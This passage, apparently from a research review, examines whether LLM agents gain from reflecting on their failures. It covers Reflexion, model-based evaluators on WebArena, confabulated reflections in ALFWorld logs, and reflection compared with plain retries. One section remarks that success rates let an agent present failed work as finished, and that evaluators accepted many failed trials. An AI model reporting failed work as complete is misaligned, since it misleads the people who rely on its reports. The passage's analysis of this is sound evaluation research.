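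Zhang returned to GSM8K with open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases, and in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On GSM8K, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers but changed 31 of its 1,220 correct answers to wrong ones. It was about eleven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a correct one to a wrong one, but its accuracy fell because, with so many answers already correct, it needed a ratio above twelve to improve. Zhang had capped the length of the model's reasoning, and about half of its first attempts hit the cap, so this doesn't test the model at full strength. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. It changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had started with only 230 correct answers.

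*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares Reflexion with and without external tools such as web search. Averaged over several models, Reflexion without tools lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 69.5% on HotpotQA and from 86.5% to 67.6% on GSM8K. With tools, it raised accuracy to 88.0% and 89.9%. The losses without tools agree in direction with the results of Huang and colleagues, but their size is doubtful because the paper's own results conflict. On competition mathematics problems, the main results show Reflexion without tools losing 10 points, while a separate cost comparison on 150 such problems shows it gaining 4. Self-Refine, which also relies on the model's own criticism, gained about 5 points on both HotpotQA and GSM8K.

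Reasoning models already check and revise their work before they answer, which may be why Tie and colleagues found that further correction helped these models little. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this built-in revision can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer it reached partway through its reasoning.

### An evaluator that sees the web page

In the second experiment, the evaluator received new information. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a GPT-4 agent with Reflexion on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, such as finding the cost of a cancelled order. A handwritten check of each task's result serves as the official grader.

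The researchers replaced this grader with models that were given the user's instruction, the agent's actions, its reply and the last web page. Including earlier pages had not improved the verdicts in preliminary tests. One evaluator used GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, to judge a screenshot of the page directly. In the other two, a smaller model described the screenshot and a text-only model, GPT-4 or Mixtral, gave the verdict. The smaller model was not given the user's instruction because, when it was, it tended to describe things that the task called for but that weren't on the page.

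The agent had up to three retries per task. The success rates below come from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Web Agents*, a workshop version of the paper by Pan, Zhang and colleagues. The official grader determined all of them. Without retries, the agent succeeded on 15.6% of the tasks.

| Evaluator in the loop | Accuracy of verdicts | Success after one retry | Success after three retries | Gap to official grader |
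|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official grader | – | 21.9% | 25.9% | – |
| GPT-4V | 80.6% | 19.7% | 20.2% | 5.7 points |
| Description + GPT-4 | 82.1% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 6.9 points |
| Description + Mixtral | 74.4% | 18.1% | 18.1% | 7.8 points |

All three model-based evaluators helped. GPT-4V produced a little under half the improvement that the official grader did, and the Mixtral version produced about a quarter. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model may read a web page much better.

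The experiment didn't include retries without reflection, so it can't separate the value of the reflections from the value of extra attempts. It does isolate the effect of the verdicts fairly well, because the agent wrote its own reflections in every condition. The evaluators also explained their verdicts, but the loop discarded the explanations. Discarding them may have helped, because in a small sample of correct verdicts, about one in ten rested on faulty reasoning. In one case, the evaluator rejected a trial for not adding up the total, when the agent's actual mistake was failing to limit a list of orders to food.

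### Whether better verdicts gave better loops

Pan and colleagues conclude that the improvement grows with the evaluator's capability. This is roughly true, since the official grader did best and the least accurate evaluator did worst. But the most accurate of the three models came second among them, behind GPT-4V, though the gap is only about ten tasks and may be chance. Accuracy may also be a poor guide here, because the agent failed about 86% of the tasks used to measure it. An evaluator that rejected every trial would therefore be about 86% accurate, better than all three models, but useless in a retry loop.

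False negatives lower the success rate much more than false positives do. Pan and colleagues observed that when an evaluator rejected a successful trial, the agent nearly always failed on the retry, so a false negative loses almost one whole success. A false positive loses only the chance that a retry would have worked. With the official grader, 84.4% of tasks failed on the first trial, and the first retry solved 6.3% of all tasks, so that chance was about 7.5%. By this estimate, one false negative lowers the success rate as much as 13 false positives.

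The earlier formula extends to this case. As before, let a be the share of successful trials that the evaluator accepts and b its miss rate. After one retry, the change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = (1-p)(1-b)\,r - p\,(1-a)\,h$$

The official grader has a = 1 and b = 0. With p = 0.156, r = 0.075 and h close to 1, we can roughly estimate a and b for each evaluator from its accuracy and first-retry result. By these estimates, GPT-4V accepts about 95% of successes and misses 22% of failures. The description-plus-GPT-4 version is stricter, accepting about 82% of successes and missing 18% of failures. This difference would explain how it could be more accurate overall but produce a worse retry loop. The estimates assume that the evaluators behaved alike on the two sets of trials, and different results on a handful of tasks would change them.

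Shinn and colleagues preferred false negatives, but their programming agent could keep its old code after a mistaken rejection, while a web agent has to repeat the whole task. The disagreement also comes from using success rate as the measure, since it doesn't penalise an agent for presenting failed work as finished. On the estimates above, more than half of the first trials that GPT-4V accepted had failed. Someone relying on the agent's report would have good reason to want a stricter evaluator, even if that meant losing some successes.

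### Why the page may have helped

The two experiments differ in their starting scores as well as in the evidence available to the judge. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K and the web agent at 15.6%, so the web agent had far fewer successes to lose. But its low start can't explain the whole improvement. If the agent had retried every task regardless of the verdict, it would have gained about 6 points from tasks it failed at first and lost nearly all of its original 15.6. The evaluators must have told successes from failures reasonably well for the score to rise.

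A likely reason is that an evaluator looking at the final web page can check whether the order is there or the setting has changed, which may be much easier than carrying out the task. A model that rereads its own solution to a mathematics problem has only the reasoning that produced the answer. Stav and colleagues found a similar advantage without any outside evidence on Boolean satisfiability problems, where a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. These values are hard to find but simple to check. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6%, and none of the five models changed correct answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the problems.

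Pan and colleagues didn't test an evaluator that saw only the agent's actions and reply, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from the page and how much from having a separate judge. Evaluators that saw the page could still be wrong. In one task, the agent had to copy a software project, and the final page showed an error message because the copy had failed. All the evaluators overlooked the message and passed the trial.

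## False lessons carried from one attempt to the next

Even when the verdict on an attempt is right, the agent can blame the wrong step or misremember the task in its reflection. Because the reflection stays in memory, the error can mislead the agent in later attempts too. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warned that an agent that wrongly concludes an approach never works will stop trying it, and so never discover the mistake.

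In *Honest Lying*, Prakhar Dixit, Sadia Kamal and Tim Oates searched for such reflections in the logs Shinn and colleagues released with Reflexion. They call the problem "memory confabulation", after the psychologists' term for mistaking something made up for something observed. Their most striking number may be an artefact, but part of their evidence doesn't depend on it.

### How often the reflections repeat

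The logs cover up to 15 trials on each of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. On 50 of them, the agent failed the first trial and so wrote at least one reflection. For each of these, Dixit and colleagues calculated a Reflection Repetition Rate:

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{\text{reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections} - 1}$$

Two reflections count as near-copies if a standard string-comparison routine scores their similarity at 0.85 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The near-copy rate is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. With 14 reflections, 7 near-copies give a rate of 7/13, or 0.54. The researchers call the memory "frozen" when the rate reaches 0.5.

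They found frozen memory in 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent needed an average of 7.6 trials for these and 1.5 for the other 34, and the rank correlation between repetition and number of trials was 0.81. Some of that correlation comes from the formula, because a later reflection has more earlier ones to resemble, so the repetition rate tends to rise with the number of trials. An average of 1.5 trials also implies that roughly half or more of the other 34 tasks had a single reflection, with no earlier one to copy.

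Repetition doesn't show that a reflection is false, either. An agent that correctly noted three times that the lamp was on desk 1 would have a rate of 1. But a memory that stops changing is not much use. It has room for only three reflections, and all three may repeat a lesson that has already failed to help.

The repetition may come partly from how the model selects words. Reflexion extends the ReAct agent design, and the code released for ReAct (Yao, 2023, *ReAct Prompting*) always selects the most likely next word. If the Reflexion runs used the same setting, an agent that failed in the same way twice would write nearly the same reflection both times.

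### The mug that became a tomato

Dixit and colleagues tested whether the reflections were true by checking whether they named the right object. The name of each ALFWorld task's folder includes the object and its destination, such as Mug and CoffeeMachine, so the researchers searched the stored reflections for the object in the folder name. None of the 121 reflections from the 16 frozen tasks mentioned the right object.

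The clearest case is task 22. According to the folder name, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections are about a tomato and a microwave. According to the researchers, the agent made up a different task after its first trial and pursued it for 14 trials, although the simulator printed the correct task at the start of each one. The reflections also get both the object and the destination wrong in tasks 20 and 41, and the object but not the destination wrong in tasks 106, 113 and 118.

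The check is crude because it counts a reflection that names no object, such as "I should open the drawers before I check the shelves", as confabulated even if it is true. But this flaw can't explain the tomato case.

The bigger problem is that the agent eventually solved most of these tasks. According to the paper's summary, the original agent solved none of the 16 within ten trials, but the entries for the individual tasks contradict this. They add up to 121, the number of reflections, so each entry evidently counts the failed trials on that task. Twelve of the entries are below ten, which would mean the agent solved those tasks within ten trials. The other four are 12 or higher, which fits the original experiment, where four tasks remained unsolved after 12 trials.

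In 12 of 16 cases, an agent whose reflections supposedly never named the right object still completed the real task within ten trials. The agent may have eventually ignored its memory, but the successes would be easier to explain if the reflections had been about the right task all along.

### A possible mix-up of task numbers

That could be so if the task numbers in the logs don't match the folders that Dixit and colleagues looked up. "Put a cool tomato in microwave" is a real ALFWorld task, and *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) includes a run of it, so the reflections for task 22 would fit another task in the benchmark. If the reflections were filed under the wrong number, they would be certain to match some real task. A model making up a household task could also match a real one by chance, since ALFWorld builds its tasks from a few templates.

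A number does not permanently identify a task. In Yao's code, the number is a counter that goes up each time the program resets the simulator, and the program reads the name of the task file separately. According to the documentation for TextWorld, the game engine underneath ALFWorld, a reset starts the next game in the pool, and a random generator shuffles the order. If the researchers' copy of the benchmark listed the tasks in a different order from the 2023 runs, their task 22 would not be the task 22 in the logs.

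A mix-up would explain a score of exactly zero. If the agent were really forgetting, the right object would probably still appear occasionally in 121 reflections. A mix-up might also explain task 35, where the agent reportedly followed a search route based on the layout of a previous environment. Reflexion keeps a separate memory for each task, so it's unclear how the layout of another house would get into the memory for this one.

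However, the prompts contain worked examples from other tasks, and a weak model might copy an object or a route from one of them. GPT-3.5, the model named for these logs, is weak by current standards, so real confabulation is quite possible.

The logs should show whether the agent lost track of its task. An ALFWorld trial opens with a line that begins "Your task is to", and the public repository from Shinn and colleagues has a folder for the household runs. If the line for task 22 names a mug, the agent did lose track. If it names a tomato, the reflections were right and the zero is an artefact. Dixit and colleagues say their check used only the folder names and the reflections, and they report no comparison with the task lines in the logs.

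They could also run the object check on the 34 tasks whose memory wasn't frozen. The agent solved those quickly, so if their reflections hardly ever name the right object either, the numbering is probably wrong. It is not yet known whether the agent ever mistook the mug for a tomato. Wrong numbering wouldn't affect the repetition rates, because they compare reflections only within the same task's memory.

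### Retrying with the memory wiped

A hard task may produce many failures and many similar reflections even if the reflections do no harm. To test whether memory had caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5, wiping the memory before each trial and allowing ten trials. The agent solved two of the tasks in one trial each and none of the other 14. The two it solved both involved examining an object under a desk lamp, and had taken 7 and 8 trials in the original logs.

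The researchers conclude that the stored reflections had misled the agent on those two tasks. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. They picked the 16 tasks because the original runs went badly, and in any rerun of such a set, a few tasks will go better by chance. A second run with the memory left on would have shown how many improve by chance, but they don't report one.

It is also unclear what "one trial" means. If the agent succeeded on its first trial, memory can't be the reason, because an ordinary Reflexion agent also starts its first trial with an empty memory. More likely, the figure counts failed trials before the success. A separate run with GPT-4o mini, which also solved these two tasks in "1", supports this reading. The model wrote 142 reflections, which is ten for each of the 14 unsolved tasks plus one for each of the two it solved. If so, the agent without memory succeeded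 on its second trial, while the original agent, with one reflection in memory, failed again on its second.

The 14 failures are harder to explain. The original agent, with a memory supposedly full of falsehoods, solved 12 of the 16 tasks within ten trials, while the new agent, with no memory, solved two. A weaker model version or weaker prompts in the rerun would explain this gap more plausibly than a large benefit from false reflections. Alternatively, if the numbers are mixed up, the rerun used different tasks, and the comparison for the two desk-lamp tasks is invalid too.

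### Giving the agent its failed actions

Tyen and colleagues found that models corrected more of their mistakes when told where the mistakes were. *Honest Lying* automates this step. After a failed trial, a parser searches the record for fixed patterns and picks out every action that got the reply "Nothing happens" and every action the agent kept repeating. The harness adds these actions and the task line to the reflection prompt. The prompt tells the model not to invent its own interpretation, to explain each failure in one sentence, and to write a plan that names the exact objects and places.

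The researchers compared this with a smaller change, in which the model itself still diagnosed the failure but had to quote a failed step, explain why it failed and then write a plan.

| Version | Solved, of 16 | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 0 in the summary, 12 by the individual entries | 0 of 121 | 0.64 |
| Memory wiped | 2 | – | – |
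| Model must quote a failed step | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Parser supplies the failed actions | 3 | 134 of 156 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary Reflexion with GPT-4o mini | 2 | 142 of 142 | 0.53 |

With the parser, 86% of reflections named the right object, and they were much less repetitive. But the prompt gives the model the task line and asks for exact objects, so a high score is nearly automatic and shows only that the model read that line. The paper doesn't test a version with the task line but no parsed failures, so we can't tell whether the failed actions contributed anything. The reruns also don't include ordinary Reflexion with GPT-3.5, so part of the increase from 0% to 86% may come from comparing old logs with new ones.

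The number of solved tasks is a better measure, and the agent solved one more task with the parser than with no memory. That was task 35, which required examining a mug with a desk lamp. The agent spent its early trials on a search plan that didn't suit the house. Once it could see in the prompt which action had returned "Nothing happens", it looked for another lamp and finished in 33 steps. That is how the method should work, but this is only one task in one run.

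The parser finds the action that failed but doesn't identify why it failed. The paper's example of a parsed failure is "put mug 1 in coffeemachine 1", followed by "Nothing happens". In the examples Yao gives the agent for the same benchmark, the working command has the form "put spraybottle 2 in/on toilet 1". The agent may have had the right mug at the right machine and typed the command wrongly. A model given only "Nothing happens" has to guess the cause, and it could just as well conclude that the mug belongs somewhere else. Dixit and colleagues suggest adding explanations to the simulator's replies, which would probably help more than any change to the prompt.

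Naming the right object was not enough for GPT-4o mini, which did so in every reflection and still solved only the two easy tasks. On task 118, it also wrote its reflections as numbered lists, then output planning text instead of commands, and got "Nothing happens" at every step for nine trials. When the researchers added the parser, it typed "check shelf 1 for book" instead of "go to shelf 1", and on one task it looped on invalid commands for 47 steps.

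### The same remedy for programs

Dixit and colleagues also tried the remedy on HumanEval, where they had found four problems with frozen memory. On one of them, which asks for a search routine that narrows in on a solution, the agent wrote nine times that its code did not update the lower and upper bounds, but it never named an input that made the code fail. For these problems, the parser extracts the failed test and the error type from the test output.

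| HumanEval problem | Original run | With the parser | Repetition rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | unsolved | unsolved | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| 77 | solved | unsolved | 0.50 → 1.00 |
| 84 | unsolved | solved on the first trial | 0.75 → 0.00 |
| 87 | solved | solved on the first trial | 0.62 → 0.00 |

The agent solved two of the four problems without the parser and two with it. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, which the researchers take as a sign that the parser loosened the frozen memory. But the results for individual problems suggest the opposite. The agent solved problems 84 and 87 on its first trial, before it had written any reflections, so the parser played no part in those results. On the other two problems, repetition rose and the agent failed both, including one it had solved in the original run. All 18 of its reflections named the type of error, so they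 were better grounded than the old ones, but they didn't lead to better programs.

### Does a bare "fail" cause false lessons?

The researchers blame bare pass/fail feedback, which leaves the agent to make up a plausible cause, whereas a failed test gives it a specific error to work on. As evidence, they compare how often memory was frozen on four of Reflexion's benchmarks: 16 of 50 household tasks, 55 of 67 WebShop shopping requests, 46 of 100 HotpotQA questions, and 4 of 23 HumanEval problems. The agent received more than a pass or a fail only on HumanEval.

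The HotpotQA entry doesn't belong in this list. The paper gives its average repetition rate as 0.059, but if 46 of 100 questions had rates of 0.5 or more, the average would be at least 0.23. From the text, 0.059 appears to be a correction rate, the share of wrong answers that the agent corrected from one trial to the next, and the 46 "frozen" questions are those it never answered correctly in seven trials. The researchers then contrast this 5.9% with 64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop as though all three were correction rates, but the last two are repetition rates, for which higher is worse.

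Without HotpotQA, the argument rests on the other three. The gap between 16 of 50 and 4 of 23 could easily be chance. WebShop does stand out. Of the 218 WebShop reflections in the frozen memories, 121 described a symptom, such as having clicked on the wrong item, without saying which size, colour or price requirement the item had failed to meet. This may help explain why reflection had added nothing in the original WebShop experiment. The hypothesis that vague feedback produces vague lessons is reasonable, but shopping, housework and programming differ in much more than their feedback.

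If false lessons are common, they could do more harm in a system that shares them between tasks. ExpeL, an agent design that builds on Reflexion, turns its experience into general rules and applies them to every task. Dixit and colleagues point out that a false rule could become established in ExpeL after two votes of agreement from the model, but they didn't test this.

### Repeating a mistake after criticising it

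A reflection can also identify the fault correctly and still have no effect. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. The task had clear rules but no single right answer. In the test's best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The obvious answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. A valid new item needed an obvious wrong answer and one correct answer, and it couldn't copy an existing item.

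In half of the 64 sessions, the models had to invent four questions. In the other half, they had to find four existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Three other model calls judged each question, and a single objection was enough to fail it. The model then wrote an explanation of each failure, a list of keywords and a set of instructions. It retried once with each of these and once with no advice.

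| Task | Valid at first | Valid after another attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17.2% | 28.1% |
| Find existing questions | 28.9% | 60.2% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% |

The score nearly doubled, but it could not have fallen, because only failed items got another attempt. The models first produced 59 valid items out of 256. Each of the 197 failures got four new attempts, and 221 of those 788 attempts (28%) succeeded.

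Of all 788 attempts, 567 failed again, and 484 of those failed in the same way as before. Those 484 are 85.4% of the repeat failures and 61% of all attempts. Weatherhead and colleagues sometimes write as if 85.4% were the share of all reflections that repeat the original mistake.

The 85% should also be compared with a baseline, because if most failures are of one kind, two failures will often match by coincidence. The researchers calculated that 74.7% would match if the repeated failures were drawn at random from the same mix of failures. The observed rate is about 11 percentage points higher. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, but it may only reflect differences between models. The baseline pools all eight models, so a model with its own habitual mistake would exceed it even if its second attempt had nothing to do with its first.

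The reflections don't seem to have caused the repetition. When the models retried without advice, 88.8% of their failures were of the same kind as the original, compared with 84% to 85% with advice, and the differences were not statistically reliable. Reasoning models improved no more than the others. The results for each model give an average gain of about 22 percentage points in both groups, although a separate comparison in the paper gives much smaller gains that are inconsistent with its own totals.

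Some of the repeated failures may be the judges' mistakes, since a judge that wrongly takes an original question for a copy may well do so again. When people rechecked a fifth of the items, their agreement with the judges was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In one clear case, o4-mini was asked to find trick questions from outside the test and chose the riddle about a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day. That riddle is one of the test's original items, but the model reasoned that it was widely shared and not part of the test. After the riddle was rejected, the model defended its choice and submitted it again. The model had correctly stated the rule against copying, and it probably knew the original items, since Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list them when asked. But it never checked its choice against those items. Weatherhead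 and colleagues recommend leaving such comparisons to a program, and a search through the published items would have caught the riddle both times.

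## Reflection compared with simply trying again

When an agent fails, reflects and then succeeds, the reflection may have helped, or the second attempt may have gone better by chance, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested a small coding model that solved 57% of a set of Python problems on its first attempt. The model solved 69% with up to eight retries when given its failed program and the test output each time, but 75% with eight retries and no information about its earlier attempts.

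The fair baseline for reflection is retrying without it. Shinn and colleagues used this baseline for their household tasks and Wikipedia questions, but they compared their programming agent mainly with a single attempt.

### Equal trials and equal tokens

A comparison of reflection with plain retry can give both agents the same number of attempts, say six each, or the same number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the tokens are equal, the agent that doesn't reflect gets more attempts, because each one uses fewer tokens.

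Reflecting can take many more tokens per trial than simply trying again, because the agent has to write its reflections and then reread them throughout the next trial. In an online-shopping experiment in *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the averages work out to about 21,000 tokens per trial with Reflexion and 5,200 without it, so the reflecting agent used about four times as many tokens over the same number of trials.

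The right way to compare reflection with plain retries depends on whether attempts or tokens are more limited. If a failed attempt places a wrong order or emails a customer, the number of attempts matters most. In a sandbox that is easy to reset, token use matters more. Plain retries can also run in parallel, while a reflecting agent has to wait for each attempt to fail before it can learn from the failure.

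Plain retry also needs a way to choose among its attempts, and a poor one can make the result worse than a single attempt. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), GPT-4o wrote database queries, and a single attempt scored 0.527 on a measure of overlap with a reference. Sampling three queries and keeping the first that returned anything scored 0.467. Using the same budget to correct the query with help from the database scored 0.542. The sampled queries also used a more random setting, which may explain part of the drop.

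### Six trials on web tasks

Bai and colleagues compared Reflexion with plain retry over six trials. They used 100 shopping requests from WebShop and 640 cases from MiniWoB, which has 64 kinds of small web-page task. The environment determined whether each trial succeeded. Both agents shared a first trial, so any difference between them arose in later trials.

| Benchmark | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) | Tokens, relative to retry |
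|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to +4.1) | 1.2 times |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +8.1) | 1.7 times |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.8) | 1.5 times |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to +12) | 3.1 times |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | +16 (+8 to +25) | 3.6 times |
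| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to +4) | 2.1 times |

Reflexion did better than plain retry in four of the six settings and worse in two, but only the 16-point gain is clearly more than chance. In that setting, Reflexion solved 19 requests that plain retry missed and missed three that plain retry solved. Shinn and colleagues had seen no improvement on WebShop, but evidently at least some models can learn from failure there.

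The 16-point gain might shrink a lot if both methods used the same number of tokens. Reflexion's extra tokens would have been enough for about 18 more plain trials on each of the 61 requests that plain retry left unsolved. Plain retry would have had to solve 16 of those requests to catch up, which requires a success rate of about 1.7% per trial. Over its first five retries, it had solved previously failed requests at about twice that rate. But requests still unsolved after six trials are harder than average, so it might still have fallen short. Much of Reflexion's extra text was probably rereading, which providers often charge less for, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

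The reflecting agent also took about six actions per trial, while the agent that simply retried took fewer than four. Part of the reflecting agent's gain may come from browsing the store for longer, though the reflections may have prompted this.

One failure resembles the frozen memories in the household logs. GPT-5.4 nano had to buy a makeup foundation in a particular shade, and in its first trial it picked the right shade of the wrong product. With Reflexion, it next tried another product without the shade, then returned to the first product in all four remaining trials.

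Bai and colleagues propose a remedy called VEX², in which the model divides its remaining trials among several possible fixes. For the foundation, the model assigned three of five trials to a different product, two to rechecking the current one and none to repeating the purchase, and it succeeded on the next trial. VEX² beat plain retry in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, and four of those gains were clearly larger than chance would explain. Like Reflexion, it has the drawback of using more tokens, in this case 1.6 to 4 times as many.

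### Hiding the reflections

Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini agents on two of the original Reflexion benchmarks, varying how often the agents saw their stored reflections. The table gives the share of tasks the agents had solved by each trial when they always saw their reflections and when they never did.

| Benchmark | Reflections | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
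|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | shown | 56.7% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| ALFWorld | hidden | 56.7% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 74.6% |
| HotpotQA | shown | 36% | 43% | 46% | 48% | 49% | – |
| HotpotQA | hidden | 36% | 42% | 44% | 47% | 50% | – |

In the household tasks, reflection helped for only the first two retries, and plain retry nearly caught up. In the 2023 experiment, plain retry stalled far behind reflection. In the Wikipedia tasks, plain retry gained 14 points here but brought no improvement in 2023. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the cause of these differences is unclear, but reflection's large advantage in the original paper was not a stable property of the method.

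The agent with reflections and plain retry solved nearly the same number of household tasks, but not all the same ones. The agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retry missed, but missed 13 that plain retry solved. Hiding the reflections in a random quarter of the retries gave the highest score, 81.3%, though its lead at the last trial over always or never showing them could be chance.

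Reflections made the agent less repetitive. Across the mixed schedules, about 38% of household trials without reflections exactly repeated the actions of an earlier failure, compared with 11% with them. None of the exact repeats succeeded. Some of reflection's early benefit may therefore come from making the agent do something different, whatever the reflection contains. A more random setting might achieve the same without the extra text, but Bai and colleagues didn't test one.

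### Equal tokens in mathematics

*Sample More, Reflect Less* compares methods using the same number of tokens rather than the same number of trials. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The loop did not use an answer key. The baseline asked the same question several times and took the most common answer.

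To match computation closely, the experiment drew 16 answers per question and calculated the accuracy of a vote using anywhere from one to 16 of them. It then compared each method with the vote that used the same number of generated tokens. This count favours reflection because it leaves out the text a model rereads.

The smallest model marked all its answers correct, so it never reflected under the published Reflexion procedure, and its scores of 74.0% and 46.0% come from a single attempt. An ordinary single attempt scored 72.0% and 47.3%. The two runs should have been nearly identical, so differences of two or three questions here are noise.

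The 3-billion model did reflect, though it accepted its first answer at once on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions. It ended about 1.5 points below voting on both benchmarks, a gap that could easily be chance. The wording of the check may matter, because the model was told to give "CORRECT or INCORRECT, then one sentence of reasoning" and so had to give its verdict before it reasoned about the answer.

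A separate, forced version skipped this check and made the model reflect and retry three times on every question:

| Model size | Benchmark | Single attempt | Forced reflection | Voting at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 72.0% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 47.3% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3 billion | GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3 billion | MATH-500 | 61.3% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
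| 7 billion | GSM8K | 88.7% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7 billion | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

Forced reflection scored 4 to 10 points lower than voting in every row. It also never beat a single attempt, although it used four to seven times as many tokens. Four of the six gaps between forced reflection and voting remain statistically reliable after a correction for the number of methods tested in each setting. Under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons in the study, only the 10-point gap in the last row remains reliable.

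As in the earlier experiments without an answer key, the model had to reconsider its correct answers as well as its wrong ones, this time after a prompt with the words "Your answer may be wrong". The results are therefore strong evidence against reflecting on every answer, but they don't measure how useful reflection is after a real failure.

Voting works only when answers can match exactly. Two repaired programs may both be correct but have almost no lines in common, so a coding agent needs tests or a judge to choose between them.

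### Anchoring on an earlier attempt

In Verma's experiment, the Qwen2.5-Coder models attempted 378 Python problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and retried only the problems where their programs failed those tests. On each retry, the model saw one of four things: only the original task, the failed program with a note that it was wrong, the failed program with its test output, or all of that with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

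| Model size | First attempt | Task only (plain retry) | Program and "wrong" | Program and test output | Program, test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they saw none of their earlier work. For the largest model, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Showing the test output had no detectable benefit over saying only that the answer was wrong, at any model size, even though the output included the failing input, the expected value and the actual value from the same tests that decided the score.

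Verma attributes the losses to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it lightly when it should start again. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% in plain retry. Longer prompts can't explain the losses, because adding solutions to other problems had no measurable effect on the models' scores.

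Reflection reduced anchoring, cutting near-identical retries by about a third. But on the smallest model, it used 5.5 times as many output tokens as plain retry. On the largest, it used 2.5 times as many and solved three more problems. Verma didn't test a reflection without the failed program beside it. This is an important omission because Reflexion's household agent carries over only its reflections.

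The old text may matter so much because it makes models more likely to repeat a failed action. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six very small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, a record of a failed tool call and its error message. Based on the models' word probabilities, the chance of picking the failed call from four candidates rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% afterwards.

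To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that said nothing about success or failure. Let C be the conversation before the attempt and a the failed call. The change in the log-probability of repeating a then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{P(a \mid C)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}{P(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{P(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}}_{\text{reading the error}}$$

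The copying term accounts for 83% of the effect. In program repair, the error message pushed the models slightly away from the failed code, but seeing the code made them much more likely to repeat it. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

When the model always chose the most likely word, deleting the failure altogether caused the most repetition, because the model was given exactly the same text as before and made the same mistake. Verma's plain retries avoided this because they chose words with some randomness. Gumaan concludes that the text after a failure should differ from the text before it, but not by adding the failed action. A reflection that describes the problem without quoting the attempt fits this well, which may be why reflections reduced exact repetition in the household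 tasks.

### When the feedback names the defect

Reflection did much better in a study of current frontier models. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write programs for 81 optimization problems, such as scheduling shifts or cutting stock material with little waste. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits the problem into a main problem and smaller ones that exchange information.

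To pass, a program had to finish within 60 seconds, produce a valid solution by the required method, and come within 1% of the best known result. Ordinary code did most of the checking, but GPT-6 Astra read each program to judge whether it used that method, and explained its verdict.

The models succeeded on 853 of 972 first attempts. For each of the 119 failures, the researchers compared fresh attempts with reflective ones. Before a reflective attempt, the same model read the failed program, its output and the judge's explanation, and wrote advice for the retry.

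| Attempts allowed, including the first | Rescued by fresh attempts | Rescued with reflection | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 of 119 | 94 of 119 | 27 |
| 3 | 83 of 119 | 110 of 119 | 27 |
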